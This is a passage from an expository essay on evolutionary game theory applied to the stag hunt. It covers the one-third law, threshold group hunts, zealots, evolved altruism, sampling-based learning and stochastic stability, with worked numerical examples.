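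Nowak and colleagues found a rule behind such results, the *one-third law*. If selection is weak and the population large, selection favours a new strategy replacing the old one when the new strategy's critical share is below one third. The one third comes from the formula for ρ, in which the fitnesses with i stag hunters appear in N − i of the products. The early stages, when stag hunters are rare, therefore have more weight than the late ones. With those weights, the average share of stag hunters on the way from none to all is one third. Selection therefore favours stag replacing hare if stag would be the better choice when a third of the population hunted it. Its payoff would then be 4/3, which is more than the payoff from a hare in the hare-1 game and less in the hare-3 game.

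There is also an exact condition for smaller populations under weak selection. Selection favours stag replacing hare in the hare-1 game if there are more than five hunters. In the hare-3 game, no population size is enough.

These results led Nowak and colleagues to redefine evolutionary stability for finite populations. An action is stable if a lone newcomer playing the other action earns less than the residents, as before, and also has less than a 1/N chance of taking over. By this standard, hare is no longer stable in the hare-1 game when there are more than five hunters, and stag is never stable in the hare-3 game. If a hare were worth between 4/3 and 8/3, each action would be stable against the other in a large population.

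The one-third law holds for many processes besides Moran's. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret proved it for a very wide class of population genetics models, although there are exceptions.

Weak selection is a more serious restriction. With w = 0.1 in the hare-1 game, a lone stag hunter among 100 has about a 0.7 per cent chance of taking over, below the 1 per cent it would have without selection. In a bigger population, stag hunters need a longer run of luck to reach the critical share, and even mild selection works against them at every step. Nowak and colleagues show that for any fixed intensity of selection, the chance of replacing a strict equilibrium shrinks to zero as the population grows. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) gets the same result by strengthening selection instead. A lone newcomer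 then has no chance, and the outcome depends entirely on which side of the critical share the population starts.

Even when favoured, a lone stag hunter among ten players fails about nine times out of ten. This route to cooperation therefore needs new stag hunters to keep appearing, as they do when players make recurring mistakes.

### Hunts that need more than two

Many hunts need more than two hunters. In Etosha National Park in Namibia, two lionesses attack a herd from the sides and drive it towards one or two others waiting in the centre. The method fails with two lionesses, works with three and better with four. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) uses this example to introduce a model in which a group of N succeeds only if at least M members cooperate.

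Each cooperator contributes c. If the number of cooperators, k, is at least M, every group member receives kFc/N, an equal share of the total contribution multiplied by F, whether or not they contributed. If k is below M, nobody receives anything and each cooperator still loses c.

With N = M = 2, the model reproduces the two running examples. The cost of cooperating, c, is the hare payoff that a stag hunter gives up. Setting c = 1 and F = 4 and adding 1 to every payoff gives the hare-1 game. Setting c = 3 and F = 4/3 and adding 3 to every payoff gives the hare-3 game.

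If the hunt can succeed without everyone, a hare hunter keeps his hare and may still get a share of the stag. This brings back the temptation to free-ride that Hume described in his example of a thousand neighbours.

A hunter who decides whether to join therefore faces three possibilities:

- If fewer than M − 1 of the others cooperate, joining costs c and achieves nothing.
- If exactly M − 1 cooperate, his joining makes the hunt succeed, and he receives MFc/N.
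- If M or more already cooperate, his joining raises his own share by only Fc/N.

When a fraction x of the population cooperates, let R(x) be the chance that enough others are already hunting, plus M times the chance that they are exactly one hunter short. Joining is worthwhile if (F/N) × R(x) is greater than 1. When cooperators are rare, R(x) is close to zero, because the hunt would fail even with one more hunter. R(x) is highest at x = M/N, where one more hunter is most likely to matter. If the hunt doesn't need everyone (M < N), R(x) then falls to 1 as cooperation becomes universal.

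This shape leads to three outcomes, depending on F and N. If F is greater than N, a contribution repays its cost even when success is certain. There is then one interior equilibrium (one with both cooperators and defectors), and it works like the critical share in the two-player game. If F is somewhat less than N, there are two interior equilibria. Cooperation dies out below the lower one. Above it, the population moves to the higher one, a stable mixture in which defectors benefit from the cooperators' contributions. If F is smaller still, so that F/N is below 1/R(M/N), cooperation always dies out. The paper prints this last bound as R(M/N), but the reciprocal follows from its payoffs.

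The smallest example with two interior equilibria is a three-person boat that needs at least two rowers. With c = 1 and F = 2.5, if one other person rows, rowing earns 0.67 and resting earns 0. If both others row, rowing earns 1.5 and resting earns 1.67. The tipping point is at 46 per cent rowers and the stable mixture is at 88 per cent. If the boat needed all three, the tipping point would rise to 63 per cent, but above it everyone would end up rowing, since nobody could rest without stopping the boat.

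Larger groups have the same trade-off. Suppose ten hunters have the payoffs of the hare-1 game, with c = 1 and F = 4, so each gets 4 when all take part.

| Hunters needed out of ten | Share of cooperators needed to start | Share at which the population settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | No starting share is enough | 0% |
| 8 | 72% | 87% |
| 9 | 78% | 97% |
| 10 | 86% | 100% |

Cooperation can thus be harder to sustain when the hunt needs fewer hunters. When seven are enough, the chance that one hunter's choice decides whether the hunt succeeds is too small to outweigh the gain from staying away. With the payoffs of the hare-3 game, a group of ten can sustain cooperation only if the hunt needs all ten, and the population must start with about 97 per cent cooperators.

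Other threshold models give partly similar results. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) studies groups that must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It finds that a higher threshold raises the level of cooperation at the stable equilibrium but shrinks that equilibrium's basin of attraction. In *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, the game is always a stag hunt when success requires every member to contribute, but it becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the threshold is intermediate and the cost is high enough.

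Group size matters even when no one can free-ride. If the hunt needs everybody, each hunter depends on all N − 1 others, and the critical share becomes (h/4)^(1/(N − 1)).

| Hunters, all of them needed | Critical share, hare-1 game | Critical share, hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 87% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% |
| 10 | 86% | 97% |

In the hare-1 game, most starting points lead to stag when agents play in pairs, but most lead to hare when they play in groups of ten with the same payoffs. Experiments with small and large groups can test this prediction.

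Pacheco and colleagues found that cooperation is even harder to establish in small populations. If the whole population forms a single group, everyone gets the same share of the catch but only cooperators contribute to it, so defectors always earn more. Imitators compare their earnings with other people's, not with what they themselves would have earned by acting differently, so they copy the defectors even when a cooperator would earn less by defecting.

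In one of their examples, groups of ten need five cooperators and F is 12. In a population of 10, cooperators are at a disadvantage whatever their share. In a population of 20, they have an advantage only when they make up about half the population. In a population of 40, there is a single tipping point, as in an infinite population. A small population therefore hurts cooperators here, whereas it made a lucky takeover by the lone stag hunter easier.

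### Hunters who always turn up

People who cooperate whatever happens, whom game theorists call *zealots*, might help a population get past its tipping point. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) shows that in a two-player stag hunt, if zealots alone exceed the critical share, everyone who responds to payoffs ends up cooperating too. With fewer zealots, joint defection can persist, but fewer of the other players need to cooperate for the population to escape it. In simulations of one stag hunt, *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) found that cooperation among ordinary players jumped from almost none to full when zealots reached about 15 per cent. The running games would need more than 25 and 75 per cent zealots, respectively.

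In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that adding zealots, players who always cooperate, to a multiplayer threshold game in which free riders share the proceeds makes cooperation easier to start but lowers the level at which it settles. Dolan (2026) explains in *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain* that ordinary players in the model can't tell zealots from other cooperators, so zealots affect them only by changing how many contributors a group is likely to contain.

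The three-person boat shows how both effects arise. Without zealots, the tipping point is at 46 per cent rowers and the stable mixture at 88 per cent. These figures describe the whole population, so they stay the same if 30 per cent of it are zealots, who always row. Only 22 per cent of the others then need to row to reach the tipping point, and once the population passes it, the share of them who row settles at 82 per cent. In this example the zealots row in place of some of the others, and total participation does not fall.

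If zealots make up more than 46 per cent, the tipping point disappears and everyone else moves to the stable mixture, even if none of them rowed at first. With a higher return, such as F = 4, everyone rows if there are enough zealots. Dong and colleagues report both full cooperation and a stable mixture as new attractors (states that a population moves towards) in infinite populations. In finite populations, the double effect largely persists as the population becomes very large. In other cases, zealots either make little difference or consistently help.

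The drawback of zealots depends on free riding. When a hunt needs every member, as in the two-player game, nobody can free ride on a zealot's effort, so zealots can only help.

### Selection on what hunters want

So far selection has acted directly on what people hunt. It could also act on how carefully they reason, or on what they care about. Salahshour and Couzin study the last possibility in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025). Each individual in their model inherits a degree of altruism δ between 0 and 1, and values an outcome at (1 − δ) times his own payoff plus δ times his partner's. The two partners then play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these values as its payoffs. Reproduction depends only on the actual payoffs, so altruism survives only if it brings altruists more food.

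It can do so because partners know each other's δ. Suppose hare hunters compete for the hares, with R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. An individual with δ above 1/2 prefers to hunt stag even when his partner hunts hare, because his own loss of 1 matters less to him than his partner's gain of 1. His partner knows that he will hunt stag either way, so the partner's best response is to hunt stag too, and both earn 3.

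Two selfish hunters have no such assurance. The model assumes they play the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag half the time and earns 1.5 on average. An altruist earns 3 with every partner, while a selfish hunter earns 3 only with altruists. The stag hunt simulations began with 10,000 selfish individuals, whose δ occasionally mutated at random, and ended with a population of unconditional cooperators.

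Selection can start the hunt this way, but the result depends on the strong assumptions that players compute equilibria without error and see exactly how altruistic their partners are. If hunters could fake altruism, their partners would have no reason to trust it. Salahshour and Couzin suggest that reputation or life in a small group could show players how altruistic others are, and they acknowledge that uncertainty about other people's motives might change the result.

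The mechanism also works only if T is greater than P. An individual hunts stag beside a hare hunter only if δ is above (P − S)/(T − S), and in the running games this threshold is 1, the highest possible value. A hare hunter in those games gets the same payoff whatever the partner does, so someone who hunts stag alone gives up a hare without helping the partner, and even a perfect altruist would be indifferent. Under the model's rule that players use the mixed equilibrium when there is one, altruists in the running games would earn slightly less than selfish hunters. Altruists need less assurance before hunting stag, and their partners, knowing this, hunt stag less often in the mixed equilibrium.

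## Does judging from a few trials favour cooperation?

Imitators need to see how well other people eat, and best responders need to know what the whole population hunts. A newcomer who knows neither can still try each hunt a few times and keep to the one that went better. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, built a theory of games on this rule. Their example is a person who has just moved to a town, tries each route to work once or several times, and then always takes the one that went best. He may reject the best route because he tried it on the day of a baseball game. His choice then adds to the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

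A *procedurally rational* player tries each action k times, each time with a new partner, and adopts the one with the better average result, tossing a coin if they tie. The term comes from Herbert Simon and refers to how people decide, not whether their decision is the best possible. The player doesn't need to know the payoff table, or even that the partner's choice affects his results. In a *sampling equilibrium*, newcomers who choose this way hunt stag exactly as often as the population they sampled. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that the trials could be real or imagined from the player's experience of similar situations.

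Their theory describes the equilibrium and leaves out how a population gets there. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, added that part. Hunters leave the population at a constant rate, and newcomers take their places, sample both actions and keep their choice for as long as they stay. If x is the share of stag hunters and w(x) the chance that a newcomer chooses stag, then

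**dx/dt = w(x) − x**

where one unit of time is a hunter's average stay.

### Trying both hunts

Suppose newcomers try each action once. Hunting hare always yields 1 or 3, depending on the game. Hunting stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so in both games a newcomer adopts stag exactly when his partner on the stag trial hunted stag. In effect, he copies one randomly chosen person. He therefore adopts stag with probability x, the current share of stag hunters, and that share stays where it started. Osborne and Rubinstein give a similar example with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, in which every share is an equilibrium.

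With two trials, the average from stag can be 0, 2 or 4. In the hare-1 game, one success is enough to beat the hare, so the chance of choosing stag is 1 − (1 − x)², which is greater than x. In the hare-3 game, both trials must succeed, so the chance is x², which is less than x.

Sampling can therefore start stag hunting in the hare-1 game, which selection could not do in a large population. When 1 per cent of the population hunts stag, hare is the better choice. But about 2 per cent of newcomers meet a stag hunter in one of their two stag trials, overrate stag and choose it. That is more than the existing 1 per cent, so stag hunting spreads. In the hare-3 game, the same kind of sampling error destroys cooperation. When 99 per cent hunt stag, about 2 per cent of newcomers meet a hare hunter, average 2 instead of 4 and choose hare. Going from 1 to 99 per cent stag hunters in the first game,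 or from 99 to 1 per cent in the second, takes about 9 units of time.

More trials eventually bring back the importance of the starting point:

| Trials of each action | Hare-1 game | Hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The share stays where it started | The share stays where it started |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Stag takes over from any mixed start | Hare takes over from any mixed start |
| 5 | Stag takes over from above 13% | Stag takes over from above 87% |
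| 6 | Stag takes over from above 8% | Stag takes over from above 92% |
| Very many | Stag takes over from above 25% | Stag takes over from above 75% |

The change comes at five trials because one success in five averages 0.8, which is less than a hare is worth in the hare-1 game. A newcomer needs two successes to prefer stag, and when stag hunters are rare, hardly anyone has two. In the hare-3 game, one failure in five still leaves an average of 3.2, so a single failure no longer deters people from hunting stag.

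More careful players can therefore do worse. If a hare-1 population starts with 5 per cent stag hunters, everyone ends up hunting stag when newcomers try each action four times, but nobody does when they try each five times. In the hare-3 game, a population that starts with 95 per cent stag hunters gains from going from four trials to five. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that more research by everyone can leave everyone worse off. They also prove that as k grows, sampling equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria.

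The neutral result for one trial holds only for pairs. If a hunt needs three people, a stag trial succeeds only when both partners hunt stag, which has probability x². Newcomers who judge from one trial then abandon stag in both games. In the hare-1 game, the tipping point is 62 per cent with two trials and 39 per cent with three, compared with a critical share of 50 per cent for that hunt.

In other games too, results with one trial are a poor guide to results with several. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who try each action once all end up defecting. But Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, found that with two or more trials, between 28 and 50 per cent of players cooperate in the long run, provided the gains from defecting are small enough. Some newcomers meet more cooperators by chance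 while cooperating than while defecting, and wrongly attribute this to their own cooperation. Arigapudi and colleagues also argue that two or three trials are more realistic for the laboratory, since each trial of a worse action costs money and comparing long samples takes effort. Players can't make this mistake about cooperation in the running games, because a hare is worth the same whoever the partner is.

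### When desertion is the worst outcome

Bairagya and Chakraborty use one-trial players to explain how early human hunters came to cooperate. Such players don't drift towards stag in an ordinary stag hunt, so the explanation depends on changing the payoffs. They describe humans as unusually sensitive to cheating and so concerned for their reputation that they would rather be cheated than be seen to cheat. A hunter should therefore value taking a hare while his partner waits for the stag even less than being left waiting himself.

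With joint stag worth 1 and joint hare worth 0, the new order is 1 > 0 > S > T. This is the *coordination-II game*, a changed stag hunt in which a hunter's worst outcome is to desert a cooperating partner. The running games would become coordination-II games if desertion lowered a hunter's payoff by more than 1 in the hare-1 game and more than 3 in the hare-3 game, leaving him with a negative payoff even though he brings home a hare.

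A newcomer who now tries each action once can have three kinds of experience:

- His partner on the stag trial hunts stag, with probability x. He gets 1, the best possible result, and adopts stag.
- His partner on the stag trial hunts hare, and so does his partner on the hare trial. He compares S with 0 and adopts hare.
- His partner on the stag trial hunts hare, but his partner on the hare trial hunts stag. He compares S with T and adopts stag, because being let down was less bad than letting someone down.

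The third case has probability (1 − x)x. The total chance of adopting stag is therefore x + (1 − x)x, or x(2 − x), and the share of stag hunters grows at rate x(1 − x). Every population that starts with some stag hunters ends up at joint stag. Sethi had derived the same result 25 years earlier, in his first example. He also showed that the drift disappears when T is greater than S, as it is in an ordinary stag hunt.

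### A contest between two kinds of player

What Bairagya and Chakraborty add is the question whether one-trial players could survive among more rational ones. In their model, two players meet and each works out what the other will do by imagining a long series of rounds. Let xₘ be the first player's belief, after m rounds, that the second will hunt stag, and yₘ the second player's belief about the first. The first player updates by

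**xₘ₊₁ = (m × xₘ + BR(yₘ)) / (m + 1)**

where BR(yₘ) is 1 if a partner with belief yₘ would choose stag and 0 if he would choose hare. Each imagined choice thus counts as one more observation on top of the m earlier ones. The second player updates in the same way. Bairagya and Chakraborty mention that in a band of a few dozen people, the players could instead observe each other's real choices.

The two kinds of player differ in how they choose. A fully rational player compares the average payoffs that follow from his belief. A one-trial player tosses a coin weighted by his belief, once for each action, and picks the action with the better imagined result. The outcome depends on who meets whom:

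- Two one-trial players end up hunting stag together unless both start out certain that the other will hunt hare.
- Two fully rational players end up at joint hare if both start with beliefs below the critical share and at joint stag if both start above it. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the exact payoffs.
- When a one-trial player meets a fully rational one, the result depends on the payoffs and on both starting beliefs.

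Bairagya and Chakraborty averaged each type's payoff over all possible starting beliefs and used the averages as fitness. A population of one-trial players was evolutionarily stable against fully rational newcomers throughout the range of coordination-II payoffs. A fully rational population could resist one-trial newcomers only in a small part of that range. One-trial players do well because a pair of them always gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, while pairs that include a fully rational player sometimes get stuck with both hunting hare.

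The result also holds in finite populations of any size if selection is weak. It holds when new types appear repeatedly rather than once, and when newcomers form their beliefs at random. One-trial players can also resist two-trial players, although a pair of two-trial players may end up at either equilibrium. Bairagya and Chakraborty conclude that evolution may have established cooperation by favouring less rational individuals.

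### What the changed payoffs do

This conclusion overstates the role of limited rationality. Stag is already risk-dominant in every coordination-II game, because a player loses more by deserting a stag hunter than by hunting stag while the other hunts hare. In the hare-3 game, the critical share falls from 75 per cent to less than 43 per cent once desertion is the worst outcome. A reputational cost of just over 2 is enough to make stag risk-dominant there, but one-trial players don't begin to drift towards stag until the cost exceeds 3.

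The result reverses if the running games keep their ordinary payoffs. Two one-trial players then settle on the average of their starting beliefs and often hunt different animals. Under Bairagya and Chakraborty's equations, each earns 2.67 in the hare-3 game, averaged over all starting beliefs, which is less than the 3 they could get by always hunting hare. When a fully rational newcomer meets a one-trial player, they end up either both hunting hare or both hunting stag, so the newcomer earns at least 3. In the hare-1 game, one-trial players earn 1.67 with each other, and the fully rational newcomer earns at least 2.69 against them. One-trial players are therefore not evolutionarily stable in either game.

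The reputational penalty also has to affect survival. In the model by Salahshour and Couzin, people could care about their partners while selection depended only on the food. Here the same changed payoffs determine both what hunters prefer and how many offspring they have. That could be reasonable if nobody will hunt with a known deserter, but the model doesn't include such refusals, so it assumes the penalty that a theory of reputation would need to explain.

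Even with the changed payoffs, a second trial can bring back the problem. Suppose stag hunters are rare and newcomers try each action twice. Under the stability conditions in Bairagya and Chakraborty's appendix, joint hare is stable if S is below −1 and T is above 2S. The hare-1 game has S = −1/3 on this scale, so stag still spreads. The hare-3 game has S = −3, so joint hare is stable unless T is −6 or lower, which means a hunter who deserts a partner would have to lose at least the value of two hares. With a smaller loss, a newcomer who succeeds in one of two stag trials averages only 2, which is less than a hare is worth, and a newcomer who deserts a partner once still doesn't find hare worse than stag.

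Another difficulty is that the model uses a *mean-field approximation*, which exaggerates the drift towards stag. A one-trial player's beliefs depend on coin tosses, so two players who start alike can end up with different beliefs. To get equations they can solve, Bairagya and Chakraborty replace the average response to these different beliefs with the response to the average belief. If half of the players are certain of stag and half are certain of hare, the average belief is 1/2, and the formula x(2 − x) gives a 3/4 chance of stag, although only half of the players would choose it.

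They checked the approximation by simulating pairs of one-trial players in a game with S = −0.5 and T = −1.5. Almost all pairs, started from a grid of 10,000 combinations of beliefs, moved towards joint stag, so the approximation gets the direction right. But the movement is slow. In the averaged equations, the odds a player gives to stag grow roughly in proportion to the number of imagined rounds, so going from 1 to 99 per cent confidence takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. This requires a lot of thinking from a player who is supposed to be less rational. He also has to know the payoffs, his partner's type and how his partner updates, whereas Osborne and Rubinstein's player needs to know only which actions he can take.

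The result also depends on averaging over starting beliefs. In a population where everyone already hunts stag, a newcomer has little reason to start out expecting hare, yet the model includes such pessimistic beliefs in the average. If everyone's starting belief were above the critical share, both types would always hunt stag and earn the same, so selection would favour neither. One-trial players gain their advantage when a fully rational player starts out pessimistic and has no experience that would change his belief.

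Bairagya and Chakraborty also cite experiments in which, they say, sampling equilibrium describes people's behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does. The evidence comes from *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008), in which 108 groups of eight people played for 200 rounds each, with random partners. Each of the 12 games had a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise, so the experiment couldn't show which of two equilibria people would reach in a coordination game. Sampling equilibrium fitted the data best with six trials of each action, and with six trials the starting point matters in both running games.

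Selten and Chmura originally ranked sampling your own payoffs second of five theories, with Nash equilibrium last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data, corrected some errors and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst while the other four theories do about equally well. In a reply with the same title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but maintained that the sampling theories still beat quantal response equilibrium. They also noted that the best-fitting number of trials ranged from one to six, depending on the data. These experiments support the idea that people judge from small samples, but not the choice of one trial over several, which the evolutionary argument needs.

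### Watching a few other people

A player who knows the payoffs can watch what k people hunt instead of trying each action himself. Under the *sampling best-response dynamic*, he chooses the best response to what he saw, as if his sample were the whole population. In the running games, this leads to the same choices as trying each action k times, because the payoff from hare is certain and a player learns only from the stag trials. The two rules can differ when the payoff from hare depends on the partner, as in the coordination-II game.

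Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, explain which action wins when samples are small. Their first example is almost the hare-3 game. Stag yields 4 against a stag hunter and 0 against a hare hunter, while hare yields 3 against a stag hunter and slightly more than 3 against another hare hunter. Hare is therefore 1/4-dominant, meaning that it is the best response whenever at least a quarter of the population hunts hare.

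Suppose a share x of the population hunts stag, and each player who reconsiders observes four people. If even one of the four hunts hare, that is a quarter of the sample, which is enough to make the player hunt hare. The player hunts stag only if all four do, which has probability x⁴. Since x⁴ is less than x whenever x is between 0 and 1, stag hunting declines from any starting mix of stag and hare hunters.

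The same argument works for any k of two or more. If an action is 1/k-dominant, a player who observes k people adopts it if at least one of them uses it. When a share z of the population uses the action, the chance of seeing at least one user is 1 − (1 − z)ᵏ, which is greater than z. So the action spreads from any start except one in which nobody uses it.

This explains the middle rows of the table of trials. In the hare-1 game, stag is 1/2-dominant and 1/3-dominant, so it takes over when players judge by two or three observations. The same is true of hare in the hare-3 game. With four observations, one success or failure produces an exact tie in the running games, but breaking the tie with a coin toss still moves the share in the same direction. Small samples therefore favour the action that is a best response even when few others use it, which may be stag or hare.

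In the first section's hare-1 example, 22 per cent of newcomers wrongly reject stag after three encounters. But the other 78 per cent choose it, well above the 40 per cent who already hunt stag, so a population of such newcomers ends up hunting stag.

Hare can take over even when only some players use small samples. Oyama and colleagues show that, in their example, it does so if at least 37 per cent of revising players observe four people, however many the others observe.

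The first part concerns populations in which more than a quarter hunt hare. When a four-sided die is rolled any number of times, at least one face must come up in a quarter or more of the rolls. Every face is equally likely to do so, so each has at least a 1/4 chance of coming up that often. Similarly, when exactly a quarter of the population hunts hare, a sample of any size has at least a 1/4 chance of containing a quarter or more hare hunters, which is enough to make hare the best response. When more than a quarter hunt hare, people who judge from a sample of any size choose hare with a probability at least as high as the share of the population already hunting it.

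When fewer than a quarter of players hunt hare, large samples may correctly lead players to choose stag. In the worst case for the spread of hare, only players with samples of four ever choose it. If λ is their share and z is the share of hare hunters, hare keeps spreading as long as λ(1 − (1 − z)⁴) is greater than z. In this range, the condition is hardest to meet at z = 1/4, where 1 − (3/4)⁴ is about 0.68, so λ must be greater than 0.25/0.68, or about 0.37.

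By the same calculation, two thirds of the players must observe two people if the action is 1/2-dominant, but about 15 per cent observing ten people is enough if it is 1/10-dominant. A minority of poorly informed players can therefore determine which equilibrium everyone reaches. The population also reaches it without the long waits that occur when only rare mistakes can move it between equilibria.

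With more than two actions, small samples can favour the best outcome in less obvious ways. Oyama and colleagues discuss this game, taken from the economist Peyton Young:

| Your choice | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Suppose each player observes two people. Anyone who sees at least one player of B or C does best with B or C, so A dies out. After that, a player who sees one B and one C expects 6 from B and 6.5 from C, and so chooses C. The population ends up at C, where everyone gets 8, the highest payoff in the game. In models of rare mistakes, it ends up at B instead.

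### When some people know more than others

If all players observe the same number of people, and that number is at least two, a mixture of stag and hare hunters can't last. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, prove that such a population has at most one mixed equilibrium, which is unstable. But they also show that a mixture can be stable when some players observe only a few people and others observe many.

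In the hare-1 game, for example, suppose 55 per cent of players observe two people and the other 45 per cent observe so many that they know almost exactly how common stag hunting is. If 18 per cent of the population hunts stag, the well-informed players all hunt hare, since 18 per cent is below the critical share. About a third of the others see at least one stag hunter in their sample of two and choose stag. They make up about 18 per cent of all players, so the share stays the same. If it rises a little, newcomers choose stag less often than the population does, which brings the share down again, and the opposite happens if it falls. About 30 per cent of pairs therefore go on hunting different animals indefinitely.

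The hare-3 game is the mirror image, with 82 per cent stag hunters. The result depends on how many players have small samples:

| Share of players who observe two people | Hare-1 game, starting between 0% and 25% stag | Hare-3 game, starting between 75% and 100% stag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Everyone ends up hunting hare | Everyone ends up hunting stag |
| 55% | 18% hunt stag | 82% hunt stag |
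| Above 57% | Everyone ends up hunting stag | Everyone ends up hunting hare |

Well-informed players thus prevent stag hunting from taking over in the hare-1 game, because they see that it isn't yet worthwhile. In the hare-3 game, they protect an established stag hunt from players who give up after seeing one hare hunter.

A stable mixture of this kind is possible in every symmetric stag hunt with two players and two actions, except when the critical share is exactly one half. In the hare-1 and hare-3 games, the 18 and 82 per cent mixtures attract only populations that start on the same side of the critical share as the mixture, and those that start on the other side still reach joint stag or joint hare.

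Arigapudi and colleagues also have two stronger results for two populations with different incentives. The first is that more than half of all pairs can miscoordinate, and the second is that the populations reach a mixture of actions from almost any starting point. A symmetric stag hunt doesn't meet the conditions for either result, but a hunt between unequal partners can. One of their examples is equivalent to a stag hunt in which a hare is worth 2/3 to one kind of hunter and 10/3 to the other. If half of each population observes one person and the other half observes five, about 63 per cent of the first kind and 37 per cent of the second end up hunting stag, and 53 per cent of pairs hunt different animals.

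The players with small samples do worse than they could, but Arigapudi and colleagues offer two reasons why they may not learn to look around more before choosing. In a market such as housing, first-time buyers with little information keep arriving and dealing with experienced investors. People also tend to believe that a small sample represents the whole population well, so they may see no reason to collect a larger one.

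## Which equilibrium lasts when players make mistakes?

In most of the models so far, a population that reaches joint stag or joint hare stays there. Real hunters sometimes forget the plan, misread each other or try something new. One such mistake makes no lasting difference, but enough of them at once can carry the population past the critical share.

Given enough time, this will happen at either equilibrium. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed comparing how much time the population spends at each. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if, in the long run, a population spends almost all its time there as mistakes become rare. Two papers published in 1993 gave general methods for finding that equilibrium, one by Young and the other, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Mailath, Kandori and Rob.

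### Counting mistakes

Mailath and colleagues assume inertia, myopia and mutation. *Inertia* means that only some players reconsider their choice at any time. *Myopia* means that those who do reconsider pick what is best against the others' present choices, ignoring how those choices might change. *Mutation* means that every player has a small chance of switching at random.

Their example is a dormitory of ten students, each of whom owns one of two kinds of computer. Students meet in pairs and can work together if their computers match. Two owners of the better kind get 2 each, two owners of the worse kind get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. The better computer is the better choice if more than a third of the other students own it. This isn't quite a stag hunt, because neither choice guarantees a payoff, but like a stag hunt it has a good equilibrium and a bad one.

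If everyone owns the worse computer, four students have to buy the better one by mistake before the rest will follow. If everyone owns the better computer, seven have to buy the worse one. Let ε be a student's chance of making a mistake. When ε is small, the probability of four mistakes at once is roughly proportional to ε⁴ and that of seven to ε⁷, so the students leave the bad equilibrium much more often than the good one. If ε is 10 per cent each term and everyone adjusts before the next term, the bad equilibrium lasts 78 terms on average and the good one about 110,000.

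The same count works for 100 hunters. If 26 of them hunt stag, each stag hunter has 25 other stag hunters among 99 possible partners, so the average payoff from stag is 4 × 25/99, or 1.01. That is just above the payoff from hare in the hare-1 game. With 25 stag hunters, the average would be 0.97, which is below it. In the hare-3 game, at least 76 hunters must choose stag for it to beat hare.

| 100 hunters | Hare-1 game | Hare-3 game |
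|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave joint hare | 26 | 76 |
| Mistakes needed to leave joint stag | 75 | 25 |
| Stochastically stable equilibrium | Joint stag | Joint hare |

In the hare-3 game, halving the chance of a mistake multiplies the average stay at joint stag by about 2²⁵ and the average stay at joint hare by about 2⁷⁶. So as mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends hunting stag shrinks towards zero, even though everyone would be better off at joint stag.

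In a large population, the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave is always the risk-dominant one, which has the larger basin of attraction. This can fail in a small population because a stag hunter can't be his own partner. For example, if a hare is worth 1.9, hunting stag is slightly risk-dominant. But in a population of ten, it takes six mistakes to leave the equilibrium where everyone hunts hare and only five to leave the one where everyone hunts stag, so the hare equilibrium is stochastically stable.

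Bergin and Lipman (1996) explain in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* why the starting point no longer matters in these models. If any player can make any mistake, the population can eventually move from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each state is the same wherever it began.

### Two stag hunters who happen to meet

Mailath and colleagues in effect let every player meet every other before anyone reconsiders their action, so an action's average payoff reflects the whole population. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), players instead meet one random partner, see how well each action did on average that day, and copy the more successful one. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is then stochastically stable whether or not it is risk-dominant.

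Suppose 100 hunters in the hare-3 game have all been hunting hare, and two of them hunt stag by mistake. Those two have a 1 in 99 chance of being partners. If they are, both earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so the whole population copies them and hunts stag the next day. A best responder who knew that only two people in 100 hunted stag would keep hunting hare, but these imitators see only that stag hunters earned more, and they don't allow for the luck of the pairing. Once they all hunt stag, everyone earns 4 whoever their partner is.

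A single stag hunter can't start this process, because any partner he has will be hunting hare. At least two mistakes are therefore necessary, and two are enough in a population of any size.

The reverse is much harder. Suppose all 100 hunt stag and a few hunt hare by mistake. The hare hunters earn 3, so the others will copy them only if the average stag hunter earns less than that. The mistakes do most harm when every hare hunter has a stag hunter as his partner. With j hare hunters, there are then j stag hunters who get nothing and 100 − 2j who get 4, so the average payoff from stag is

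**4(100 − 2j) / (100 − j)**

This is below 3 only if j is more than 20, so at least 21 hunters must err at once. In general, more than a fifth of the population must err. In the hare-1 game, at least 43 out of 100 must.

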